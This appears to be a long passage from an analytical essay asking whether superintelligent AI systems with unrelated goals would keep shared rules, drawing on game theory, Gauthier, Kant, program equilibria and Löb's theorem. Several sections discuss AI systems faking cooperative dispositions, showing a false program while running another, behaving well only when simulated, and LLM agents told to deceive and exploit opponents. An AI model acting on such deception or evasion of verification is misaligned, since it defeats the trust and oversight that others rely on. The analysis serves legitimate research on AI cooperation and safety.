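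The average of 2 also depends on each agent being the holder half the time. An agent that holds the prize in only 10% of its meetings averages 0.4 under the usual rule. An agent that holds it in less than 30% would be better off if there were no rule and everyone averaged 1.2 again. It still has no reason to break the rule alone, because holders would fight it.

### Commitments that others recognise

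The economist David Friedman has a similar theory of property. In *A Positive Account of Rights* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, he says that a person has a "positive right" (positive in the sense of descriptive) not to be killed if the consequences of killing that person make others unlikely to do it. Territorial animals have such rights without courts or moral philosophy. The owner of a territory fights harder the further an intruder comes in, and unless one animal is much stronger, a fight to the death leaves even the winner worse off, so the intruder retreats.

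Friedman (1994), in *A Positive Account of Property Rights*, asks how people could get from a war of all against all to settled property rights by making contracts, when nobody exists to enforce them. He imagines two farmers of about equal strength who can agree on the stream between their land as a boundary because it is an obvious one. If one then demands a small tribute, the other can credibly refuse, even though paying would be cheaper than fighting, because once he has paid anything there is no natural limit to the next demand. Friedman thinks the same reasoning helps explain why Britain fought for the Falkland Islands in 1982 at a cost far beyond what the islands were worth.

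An agreement can then become a boundary itself. In Friedman's example, an orchard owner promises a man with an axe a bushel of apples for cutting down a tree that shades the orchard, then refuses to hand them over. The woodcutter is no stronger than before, but his threat to cut down the orchard is more believable because he would now be restoring terms that both had recognised, rather than extorting apples.

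This theory gives universal freedom an advantage unrelated to ethics. In the Cato Unbound essay, Friedman argues that rights against interference are mostly easy to defend by individual commitment, because one person's claim to control his own body rarely clashes with another's. Claims to have others provide something are open-ended, so they clash constantly. The pi system and the paperclip system can both succeed if one is ready to fight for its processors and the other for its furnaces, but not if each is ready to fight for as much output as the world can supply.

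An owner's advantage in controlling property depends partly on technology. Friedman calls a person's body natural property because its owner can move it by an act of will, while anyone else needs force or threats. Software may have no such natural owner, because anyone with access to the machine running an AI system might be able to alter its code as easily as the system itself could.

Agents may also find it harder to agree on boundaries as they become more intelligent. Friedman's boundaries are focal points, like the limits in Goldstein's account of war, and they work only if both sides see the same option as special. Friedman illustrates this with two people who must pick the same number from a list without communicating. Mathematicians will probably pick 2, the only even prime, and other people will probably pick 100. They succeed because they have only a few ways of classifying numbers.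 Friedman writes that "to a mind of sufficient scope every number is unique", so such a mind would have no reason to prefer any of them.

Superintelligences might get around this by studying each other's ways of classifying things, or by agreeing to use an option that humans find obvious. Talking would be enough for choosing a number, because they want the same result. It would help less with dividing a power station, because each would argue for the classification that makes its preferred division look natural. Friedman expects violent conflict to be especially likely between cultures that see the world very differently, and two arbitrary superintelligences could differ more than any two human cultures.

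He also doubts that such norms would cover everything that matters. Nineteenth-century whalers had good rules about who owned a whale that one ship harpooned and another brought in, because any two captains gained by agreeing on a rule. They had no limit on the total catch, which would have been useful only if almost everyone followed it, and they hunted one species after another nearly to extinction. By the same reasoning, pairs of AI systems might develop rules about cables and contracts, yet the systems together might still exhaust a resource they all depend on.

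### Punishing together

In the examples so far, each victim has punished the wrongdoer itself. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, consider wrongs that no victim can deter alone. In their model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, and there is no government. Suppose a third system sells spare parts to the two systems at the power station. A part sells for 10 and costs 6 to make, and the seller can save the 6 by delivering something the buyer considers worthless. The seller values profit in the next period at 0.9 times the same profit today. If only the cheated buyer refuses to buy next time, the seller loses a profit of 4, worth 3.6 today, which is less than the 6 it saves by cheating. If both buyers refuse, it loses 7.2 in today's value, so it does better to deliver a proper part.

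The two buyers would therefore like to boycott together, but they want the parts for different purposes and have different ideas of what counts as a bad delivery. Neither can work out the other's standard, so the paperclip system can't tell when the pi system has been wronged, and can't punish the wrong.

Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. Their examples include the English common law, a merchants' guild and the elders of a village. In the model, the institution only gives the buyers and the seller a shared way to predict which deliveries will lead to a boycott, and has no power to punish anyone.

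The paperclip system still needs a reason to boycott a seller that has cheated only its neighbour. In the model, each buyer joins the boycott to preserve its own protection. If one buyer refuses to join, the other buyer and the seller conclude that it no longer finds the arrangement worthwhile. Joint boycotts then end, and the seller can cheat both buyers.

Buyers can have reason to enforce the public standard even if it often differs from their own. Suppose a good part is worth 20 to the paperclip system, and an undeterred seller would cheat it, by its own standard, one time in five. Boycotting for one period means giving up an expected gain of 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6. If a fraction r of the deliveries it objects to also violate the public standard, deterrence saves it 0.2 × 20 × r = 4r in each later period. If it weights each period at 0.9 of the one before, those savings are worth 36r today,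 so the boycott is worthwhile if r is at least one sixth. Doubt about whether the pi system will keep taking part raises this threshold, but the paperclip system can still have good reason to uphold a standard that doesn't cover most of the deliveries it objects to.

Hadfield and Weingast use the model to explain why law tends to be general, impersonal, stable and open to new complaints. A standard that protected only the pi system would lose the paperclip system's support, and if the standard changed unpredictably, neither buyer would have reason to expect future benefits from punishing today. Their argument comes closest of those in this section to supporting the claim, because agents with different values in their model enforce one public rule without a ruler or moral motives.

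Medieval Iceland is historical evidence for part of the idea that repeated dealing and enforcement can keep up rules. As Friedman describes it, courts gave verdicts but no executive carried them out, so the winning plaintiff had to enforce the judgment with help from his kin and allies.

However, Hadfield and Weingast prove only that such an order can be stable. They do not explain how it starts or how agents choose among the possible institutions. Two groups of AI systems could each have a public standard that works well, yet classify the same act differently. The standard also only needs to serve those whose help in punishing makes a difference. In the model, that means both buyers, because a boycott by one is too weak.

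### A nation of devils

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant claims that a state is possible "even for a race of devils, as long as they can think". The devils all want general laws for their own preservation, but each is secretly inclined to make an exception for itself. The task is to design a constitution under which these private inclinations check one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had none. Kant thinks this must be possible because it requires knowing how selfish beings respond to one another, not making them morally better.

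Kant's thinking devils resemble agents with high intelligence and arbitrary final goals, and he expects them to live under law. He does not make clear whether they would design the constitution themselves or obey one designed by someone else. If they need a wise lawgiver, his argument supports building institutions for AI systems more than expecting the systems to produce them.

The argument also assumes that the devils are vulnerable. They want laws because they need protection, and Kant's constitution works by setting each power against another that can cancel it. A devil that nobody could hurt would not need the laws to protect itself, and the others could not make it obey them, even together. Ten devils of similar strength can restrain any one of them, but nine can't restrain a tenth that is stronger than all of them combined.

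Kant saw a similar danger among states. He thought every state would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the world, but that nature prevents this by dividing peoples through language and religion. He also expected laws to weaken as a government's territory grew. Neither obstacle would obviously hold back a superintelligence, which could speak every language and govern distant places through copies of itself. Kant thought self-interest made peace realistic enough to be worth working for, but was not reliable enough to justify predicting it.

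### Copies, deletion and the last round

Retaliation can sustain a rule among AI systems if they care enough about the future, notice breaches, know whom to blame and do not foresee a last interaction. All of these conditions are in doubt for software that people can copy and delete.

A system that does not age can look very far ahead, but the risk of deletion can shorten its horizon. If it cares only about what happens while it exists, and there is a chance h that someone will delete it before the next round, its weight on that round is at most 1 − h. This hardly matters for a system that deals with others every hour and expects replacement in a year, but it matters a great deal for one that runs for a single task. The pi system, however, cares about its decimals. If a successor will have the same goal, and others will treat the successor according to its predecessor's record, deletion does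 not shorten the pi system's horizon. The threat of deletion also does not deter it, so a rival that wants to punish it has to reduce the number of decimals, not just destroy a copy.

Breaches are harder to deter when they often go unnoticed, because deterrence then requires more patience. If the paperclip system detects a breach with probability q, the pi system weighs a sure gain of 2 against a chance q of permanent retaliation, and the threshold becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). This is 0.5, as before, when every breach is detected, but about 0.91 when only one in ten is. Superintelligences would be better than humans at both detecting and hiding breaches, and it is hard to say which ability would have the larger effect.

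Enforcing a rule may require knowing who broke it, not just that someone did. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extend the folk theorem to players who see only an unreliable public signal of what the others did. Their central condition is that violations by different players can leave different statistical traces. If three systems share a power line and the only meter shows the total load, extra use by any of them looks the same. The systems could punish everyone whenever the load is too high, but this would often punish the innocent and waste the gains from cooperation.

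Copying makes it even harder to assign blame. Suppose one of a thousand copies of the pi system cuts a cable. The others run the same code, so the breach is some evidence about all of them, and punishing them together gives the pi system a reason to control its copies. But a rival could then use a stolen copy to get all the others punished. A system might also cheat, abandon its identity and return under a new name. Its partners could guard against this by treating every newcomer as a defector for the first two days, so that a returning cheat loses as much as it would from two days of retaliation. That deters cheating if δ is at least about 0.62, but honest newcomers lose the same amount.

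Cooperation can break down if the systems know when their dealings will end. On the last day neither can punish the other later, so both defect. Since that will happen whatever they do the day before, they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning carries back to the first day. Fudenberg and Maskin found that players in a long but finite game can still come close to any of the outcomes in the folk theorem if each sees even a small chance that the other's payoffs are not what they seem. If one system might be the kind to retaliate at any cost, the other has reason to cooperate with it until near the end. But two superintelligences that could inspect each other thoroughly might remove that doubt and so lose this reason to cooperate.

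A system can also bring about the last round itself, by disabling the other. Suppose that a surprise attack gives the pi system 5 today and, with probability w, permanently disables the paperclip system, after which the pi system gets 5 every day. If the attack fails, both get 1 a day from then on. The pi system keeps the peace only if δ(1 − w) ≥ 0.5. If w is 0.2, δ must be at least 0.625. If w is above 0.5, the pi system will attack however much it cares about the future.

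## Commitments that other agents can read

The threat of retaliation cannot deter a system that expects to disable its rival in one attack. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interested agents could cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, if each could tell beforehand how the other was disposed to act.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

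In Gauthier's terms, a straightforward maximiser does whatever best serves its own goals given what it expects others to do, so it defects in the prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with agents it recognises as similarly disposed and defects against the rest. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* describes such an agent as doing its part in the plan the players would have agreed on if they could have made binding contracts, provided it is assured that the others will do theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that plan is mutual cooperation. A constrained maximiser need not care about anyone else, and it has no reason to restrain itself towards an agent too weak to offer it anything.

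If agents always recognised one another, constrained maximisers would do better than straightforward ones, because only they would get the benefits of cooperation. Gauthier asks how reliable recognition has to be for them to keep this advantage. He sets the payoffs at 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and cooperates with it.

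Everyone can count on 1/3 from mutual defection. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 when it cooperates with its own kind and loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser exploits it, so on average it gets

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 when it exploits a constrained one, so it gets

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained maximiser does better if

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only if the chance that two of them recognise each other is more than three times the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits one of them. Suppose two constrained maximisers recognise each other 60% of the time. If straightforward maximisers fool them 10% of the time, the constrained ones average about 0.42 and the straightforward ones about 0.37. At 20% both average 0.40, and above that the straightforward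 ones do better. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold would be 2.5 instead of three.

The required ratio is about 2.1 if nine agents in ten are constrained, but 11 if only one in ten is. With recognition at 60% and exploitation at 10%, constrained maximisation is the better strategy only if more than a fifth of the population practises it. A population of straightforward maximisers would therefore stay that way, even if all its members could see that they would be better off in a population of constrained maximisers. Gauthier accepted this. Sugden points out that Gauthier shows only that constrained maximisation is better when agents can read one another well enough and enough of them are constrained.

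Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, goes further and suggests that the argument may hold only for a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation treats r as fixed, but if the other agents are also rational, they choose their dispositions too, and r depends on their choices.

### Faking the disposition

An agent would do better still if it could seem constrained and then defect. *Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier's theory, discusses this objection and his answer that people are translucent. Others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty. The value of q already accounts for successful faking, so faking defeats the argument only if it succeeds too often.

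This is plausible for humans, who find it hard to control their facial expressions or keep up a pretence for years. A superintelligence has no facial expressions to control and might keep up a pretence indefinitely. Its rivals would be better than humans at detecting pretence, but the ratio might not stay above three.

Capraro and Halpern (2016) use translucency in a slightly different sense, in which a player believes that others may notice if it switches strategies. Suppose both systems intend to cooperate, and the pi system thinks that if it defected, the paperclip system would notice with probability a and defect too. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the pi system then expects a × 1 + (1 − a) × 5 from defecting. This is no more than the 3 it gets from cooperating if a is at least one half.

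Even a sincere constrained maximiser seems to have reason to defect when it is time to act, because defecting yields more if its partner is going to cooperate anyway. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's view that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Many philosophers reject this view. The pi system might deter attacks by being disposed to blow up the power station if attacked, but once an attack had happened, blowing up the station would not help it compute digits.

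For predicting what superintelligences will do, it matters more whether an agent can give itself such a disposition and then act on it than whether acting on it is rational. Software may be able to do this by making it one of its final goals to honour contracts, as Bostrom suggested. But the paperclip system would have to be able to see that the pi system had made the change.

### Programs that recognise their own copies

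The philosopher Peter Danielson avoided the problem of players dropping their intentions by treating each player as a computer program that others can read. A conditional strategy is then a fixed algorithm that defines a kind of player, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Conditional strategies can still fail to produce a decision. If one player's rule is to match the other's move and the second player's rule is to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. If both players' rule is to match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it, and the rule doesn't determine which will happen. Programs that follow such rules by simulating each other may run forever without making a move.

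A program equilibrium is an equilibrium among programs that can read one another's code before they act. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the simplest cooperative example to a 1984 paper by R. Preston McAfee. In that example, the program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both systems submit this program, each gets 3. If the pi system submits anything else, the other program defects and the pi system gets at most 1, so neither system gains by changing its program alone.

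The game is still a prisoner's dilemma played once, with no outside enforcer. The two systems can submit identical programs to control their dealings at the power station without being copies of each other or sharing the same goals. A program doesn't need direct access to its own code to compare it with the other program's, because programs can be written to reproduce their own text, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions.

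The arrangement is fragile because it depends on the text of the programs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, is enough to break it. If the paperclip system's version had one extra comment, the two programs would defect against each other and get 1 each, even though they would otherwise behave identically. Systems from different companies would be very unlikely to write the same text by chance. They would have to agree on it first, so this program cannot explain how agents would arrive at a shared rule independently.

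### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program does instead of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that reason about each other with formal logic. One such program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the rules of proof never yield a false statement, no opponent can exploit this program, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

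The outcome is harder to predict when two of these programs meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They might seem bound to defect, since each proof appears to depend on the other.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that the two programs cooperate. Under the theorem, anyone who can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement itself. This is less trivial than it sounds, because a formal system that is free of contradictions cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true.

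1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate", and suppose that it has a proof.
2. Each program would then find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate. The statement would be true.
3. Anyone who reads the code can prove steps 1 and 2. So it is provable that the statement would be true if it had a proof.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement does have a proof.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

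An extra comment in the code makes no difference, because the proof is about what the programs do. The programs can also be written in different languages, as long as each can reason about the other.

This version allows unlimited time for the search, which no real program has. Critch proved a version of the theorem for agents that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Cooperation still follows once the permitted length is large enough, because a short proof can describe a search through a huge number of proofs without carrying it out. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since put results of this kind into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

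The search could still take far too long, since 50 symbols can form about 10<sup>170</sup> strings of only 100 characters. Capable agents would need a more efficient way to find proofs than trying every string, or each could supply a proof for the other to check, which is usually much easier than finding one.

Small changes in design can also reverse the outcome. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though this program looks more trusting than the one above. One can prove from the code that if mutual defection is provable, each copy will find the proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, mutual defection is therefore provable.

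These programs do not necessarily cooperate with a program that always cooperates. The proof-searching program does, although it could get 5 by defecting. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperation" cooperates only if the other program would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that his approximation of this strategy cooperates with itself but defects against unconditional cooperators, which gets it 5. Agents that can read each other therefore have reason to cooperate with those that would retaliate, but may have no reason to cooperate with those that would not.

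### Cooperating on the strength of a simulation

A program could run the other program and copy what it does, instead of looking for a proof. If both programs try this, the pi system's program runs the paperclip system's program, which runs the pi system's program, and so on without end.

In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them cooperates outright, which takes 20 steps on average. Each program further up the chain copies that move, so both original programs always cooperate.

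Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program does slightly worse than it would by always defecting. It cooperates 5% of the time, so it gets 0.95 on average instead of 1. The defector gets 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 on average, well below the 3 it would have got by cooperating.

The two repairs also work together. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that a proof-searching program and a simulating program cooperate with each other. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies the other program's move, so it will certainly cooperate if the proof-searching program does. Löb's theorem then supplies the proof that the proof-searching program needs. This supports convergence better than the copy-only program does, because two developers could choose different methods and their systems would still cooperate. But both methods were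 designed by people who wanted their programs to reciprocate.

### Many stable programs

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games, similar to the one for repeated games. Roughly, programs can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff.

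Suppose both systems submit the same program, which defects if the other program is different. If the programs match, the paperclip system cooperates, and the pi system defects with probability 0.6 and otherwise cooperates. The pi system averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, and the paperclip system averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If the paperclip system submits anything else, it gets at most 1, so it does best to submit the shared program. Two patient systems could sustain the same unequal payoffs by taking turns over many days, but here the payoffs are stable in a single encounter.

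Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If the paperclip system's program defects no matter what it reads, the pi system can do no better than to defect too. Readable programs therefore let the systems keep a rule without relying on future rounds, but they don't determine which rule. They may help the stronger or faster party, since a system that publishes its program first can offer its rival unequal terms to accept or refuse.

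### What a system's code reveals

All these results assume that a program can tell what another will do by reading its code. That is reasonable for a program of thirty lines, but a neural network consists of a fairly short program and a vast set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted. The paperclip system could have all the pi system's weights and still not know whether the pi system would keep a bargain. For this reason, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes a strategy held in a network's activations as an opaque black box.

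Nobody can currently prove how a large network would behave in every situation. Simulating it is more practical, but a network that can tell a simulation from a real interaction might cooperate only in the simulation. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem because the other program receives the same input, source code, in both cases. A system with cameras and memories of past events receives much more input, and another agent simulating it would have to imitate all of it. The same weights can also behave differently under different instructions, so disclosing the weights alone doesn't show how a system will behave.

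An opaque system could instead write a short, readable program and put it in control of the station's switches. The paperclip system could then verify that program without understanding the system that wrote it. But the commitment would cover only what the program controls, so the pi system could still cut its neighbour's cable while the program divided the current as agreed.

The pi system must also show that the program it discloses is the one it runs. The rules of a program game guarantee this, because the game runs whatever the players submit. At the power station, the pi system could show a peaceful program and run a different one. Some computer chips can sign a record of the software they have loaded, which a rival could check remotely. The rival would still have to trust the chip's maker and trust that the pi system had not tampered with a chip it possesses. The two systems could reduce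 the need for trust by building the controlling machine together and keeping it where both can inspect it, but neither could be sure that the other had no undisclosed copies elsewhere.

Agents do not need complete knowledge of each other to benefit. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces, which it might get by questioning the other or knowing which company made it. With complete information, this is an ordinary program game, and with none, it is the original prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful strategies spread through a population. They still assume that what a program learns about its opponent depends on the program actually submitted, but a system could try to prevent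 this by displaying a false program.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Large language models can read and write programs, so researchers can now test some of this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether 2025 models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. For each of 239 repeated prisoner's dilemma strategies from an existing library, the model had to say whether the strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% when the researchers replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that used random choices were harder to predict.

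For a rough comparison with Gauthier's condition, suppose an agent correctly recognised its own kind 88% of the time and misjudged exploiters 12% of the time. Two such agents would recognise each other about 77% of the time, more than six times as often as an exploiter fooled one of them. That would meet the condition if half the population were constrained. However, the test does not measure those two rates separately, and the library's programs were not written to deceive a reader. It is also easier to predict what a strategy does against one very simple partner than whether it will exploit a clever one.

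The researchers then had agents, all based on Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, both agents submitted a program, and the programs played ten rounds with access to each other's code. From the second stage, an agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which a player who takes one of the other's coins gains one point and the other player loses two.

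All three types generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation. According to another language model that classified the programs, deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints frequently. One deceptive agent wrote a program for the coin game that tried each of its possible moves, simulated the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best resulting score.

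The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon found that simple variants of tit-for-tat were hard to beat, and they stopped including code to read the other program. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, so much of the agents' cooperation seems to have come from ordinary reciprocity over repeated rounds rather than from readable commitments. Their agreement on tit-for-tat is also poor evidence of convergence, because the strategy is common in the text that language models learn from and all the agents used the same model.

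Adrian Hutter's *Learning in Two-Player Games Between Transparent Opponents* (2020) describes an earlier experiment with agents that learn by trial and error. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, their programs already had the structure that Oesterheld proposed, with only a few numbers left to learn. When each agent also took account of how its opponent was learning, the agents reliably learned to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They had much more trouble reaching a good outcome in the game of chicken, which has the same structure as the hawk-dove game. Each tried to make the other give way, and both could end up with the worst result.

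Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs from their experiment to calculate which types of agent would spread if successful types became more common. In the coin game, plain payoff-maximisers displaced both other types. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix.

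## Reasoning as if everyone will do the same

The pi system may be able to infer something about the paperclip system's choice from its own, even without seeing the paperclip system's code. Two agents that think about a problem in the same way will probably reach the same conclusion, so an agent that decides to cooperate might expect the other to cooperate too.

### Kant, Hofstadter and evidential decision theory

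In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant tells agents to act only on principles that they could also will to be universal laws. Someone who wants to borrow money on a promise she doesn't mean to keep should consider what would happen if everyone in need did the same. Nobody would believe such promises, so hers would not get her the money. The test forbids her to make an exception of herself, and it doesn't assume that others will copy her. Unlike Kant's principle of right, it applies to the principle behind an action as well as to outward conduct.

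The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter turned the idea into a prediction in 1983, under the name superrationality. "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer", he wrote (quoted in Istrate 2020, *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*). Two superrational players in a prisoner's dilemma expect to make the same move, so they cooperate, because the payoff is 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect.

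Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected result, given that the agent takes it, so it can recommend cooperating even if the players aren't certain they will make the same move. Suppose the pi system thinks that, whichever move it makes, the paperclip system will make the same one with probability s. The expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s, for defecting. Cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

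Kant's test gives an agent a moral reason to cooperate, but that reason may not matter to a system whose only goal is to compute decimals of pi. Superrationality and evidential decision theory appeal only to the agent's own payoff. If their inference is sound, an agent with any final goal has a reason to cooperate with agents that reason as it does.

### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists reject the inference because they judge an action only by what it causes. The pi system's choice does not affect the paperclip system's move, so defecting still gives the pi system a better outcome whichever move that is. Cooperating would be evidence that its rival will cooperate too, but would not cause the rival to do so.

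In a standard example that supports this view, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking would be evidence of having the gene, but quitting would not remove the gene or prevent cancer. Istrate notes that critics have called it "voodoo causation" and "magical thinking" to reason as if one's choice determined everyone else's.

The objection is weakest for exact copies. If two copies run the same program on the same input, with no random element, they cannot make different moves, so neither can get 5. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, tells an agent to choose as though it were deciding for every system that runs the same reasoning, so it recommends cooperating with a copy. An agent that follows causal decision theory and expects its developers to copy it tomorrow could also have reason to rewrite itself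 today to cooperate with its copies, because the change will cause them to cooperate as well. This does not give it a reason to cooperate with a system that another company has already built.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily strengthen the inference. Two systems might think more alike as both became better at reasoning. But if the pi system could already predict the paperclip system's move from other evidence, it would learn little from its own choice. It is also unclear which decision theory a superintelligence would follow, or whether training would give it a consistent one.

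### Kantian equilibrium on a fishery

The economist John Roemer developed a theory of cooperation that does not require agents to predict one another. In a Kantian equilibrium, no player would want to change their action if everyone else changed theirs in the same way. In the simplest version, players are in identical positions and each takes the action they would like everyone to take. In the multiplicative version, players may act differently, and no player would want everyone's actions multiplied by the same factor. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) points out that each agent still maximises its own payoff, so the theory does not assume that agents care about one another.

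A shared fishery shows what difference the question makes. In an example from Kordonis (2016), in *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, a large number of fishers share the same waters. A fisher who fishes at level u while the others average v gets

u(1 − v) − u².

The first term is revenue, which falls as the others fish more, and the second is the cost of effort. A self-interested fisher takes v as given and does best by choosing u = (1 − v)/2. If everyone does this, they all fish at 1/3 and get 1/9 each, or about 0.111.

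Suppose each fisher asks which level would be best if all of them chose it. Then v equals u, and the payoff becomes u − 2u², which is highest at u = 1/4. Each fisher gets 1/8, or 0.125. They all fish less and earn more. A self-interested fisher ignores the revenue that others lose when he fishes more. A fisher who imagines the others doing the same has to count the revenue he would lose to their extra fishing.

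At 1/4, no fisher would want everyone to fish more or less. But a fisher who switched to self-interest while the others stayed at 1/4 would fish at 3/8 and get about 0.141. A single Kantian among self-interested fishers would get about 0.104, less than the 0.111 it could get by fishing as they do. So a Kantian equilibrium is usually not an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, and agents stay in it only as long as they keep asking Roemer's question. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) considers agents that ask the question only about what they contribute beyond the self-interested level. It finds that a Kantian's ability to avoid exploitation depends on how it formulates the question.

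### Giving the question a limited weight

An agent can also give Roemer's question some weight without letting it decide everything. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe an agent that plays x against an opponent playing y and values the result at

(1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, and π(x, x) is the payoff if the opponent also plays x. The weight k runs from 0, for a purely selfish agent, to 1, for one that considers only what would happen if both acted alike. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent values its two moves as follows.

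| The other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 3k | 1 | k is above 1/3 |
| Cooperates | 3 | 5 − 4k | k is above 1/2 |

An agent with a k of 0.4 would cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, the opposite of what a reciprocator does. The formula has no term for rewarding or punishing the other player.

The thresholds change if agents can randomise. Two agents with the same k then always defect if k is at most 1/4, always cooperate if it is at least 2/3, and in between cooperate with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k). Full cooperation requires a higher k than it does without randomising, because occasional defection seems less harmful than constant defection. Defecting 1% of the time against a cooperator gains 0.02 on average. If both players did this, each would lose only about 0.01, because when one defected,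 the other would usually be cooperating.

*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) gives the version for many players. The agent imagines that each of the others independently switches to the agent's strategy with probability *k*. With two others and *k* = 1/2, it assigns a weight of 1/4 to both switching, 1/2 to one switching and 1/4 to neither. Kordonis has a similar model in which a fisher imagines that a fraction *a* of the others will follow its lead. The fishers then settle at a fishing level of 1/(3 + *a*), so imagining that half the others follow would reduce their fishing from 1/3 to 2/7.

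### Why evolution might favour the question

Alger and Weibull also ask which preferences would survive if agents with higher payoffs became more common. In their model, agents meet in pairs and don't know each other's preferences. Nearly all have the same preferences, but a few newcomers have different ones. If agents meet at random, newcomers almost never meet one another. If agents tend to meet others like themselves, as relatives or neighbours often do, a newcomer meets another newcomer with probability m. When siblings interact, m is 1/2 for a trait they inherit.

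A newcomer that plays x then meets a resident with probability 1 − m and another newcomer playing x with probability m. Its average payoff is the formula above with k equal to m. If the residents have this k, their strategy already maximises the formula against their own kind, so no newcomer can earn more by playing something else. Alger and Weibull conclude that evolution favours a k equal to m. When individuals meet at random, this favours selfishness.

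The result is more about behaviour than motives, because preferences that lead to the same moves do equally well. In the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, agents with any k up to 1/4 behave exactly like selfish agents, so a slight tendency for agents to meet others like themselves would not drive selfish agents out. Agents with a k of 1/2 cooperate two thirds of the time.

Something similar could happen to AI systems if developers keep copying the most successful ones and the copies mostly deal with one another. But agents in the model can't tell which kind of agent they have met, so they treat other kinds as they treat their own. The pi system could probably distinguish its own copies from the paperclip system, and would do better by cooperating only with its copies. It would also have no reason to adopt a higher k for its own sake if that meant fewer digits.

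### Learning to ask the question

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) builds Roemer's question into Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which an agent keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each situation. An ordinary Q-learner treats other agents as part of its surroundings. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learns that defecting earns more reward whatever the other agent does.

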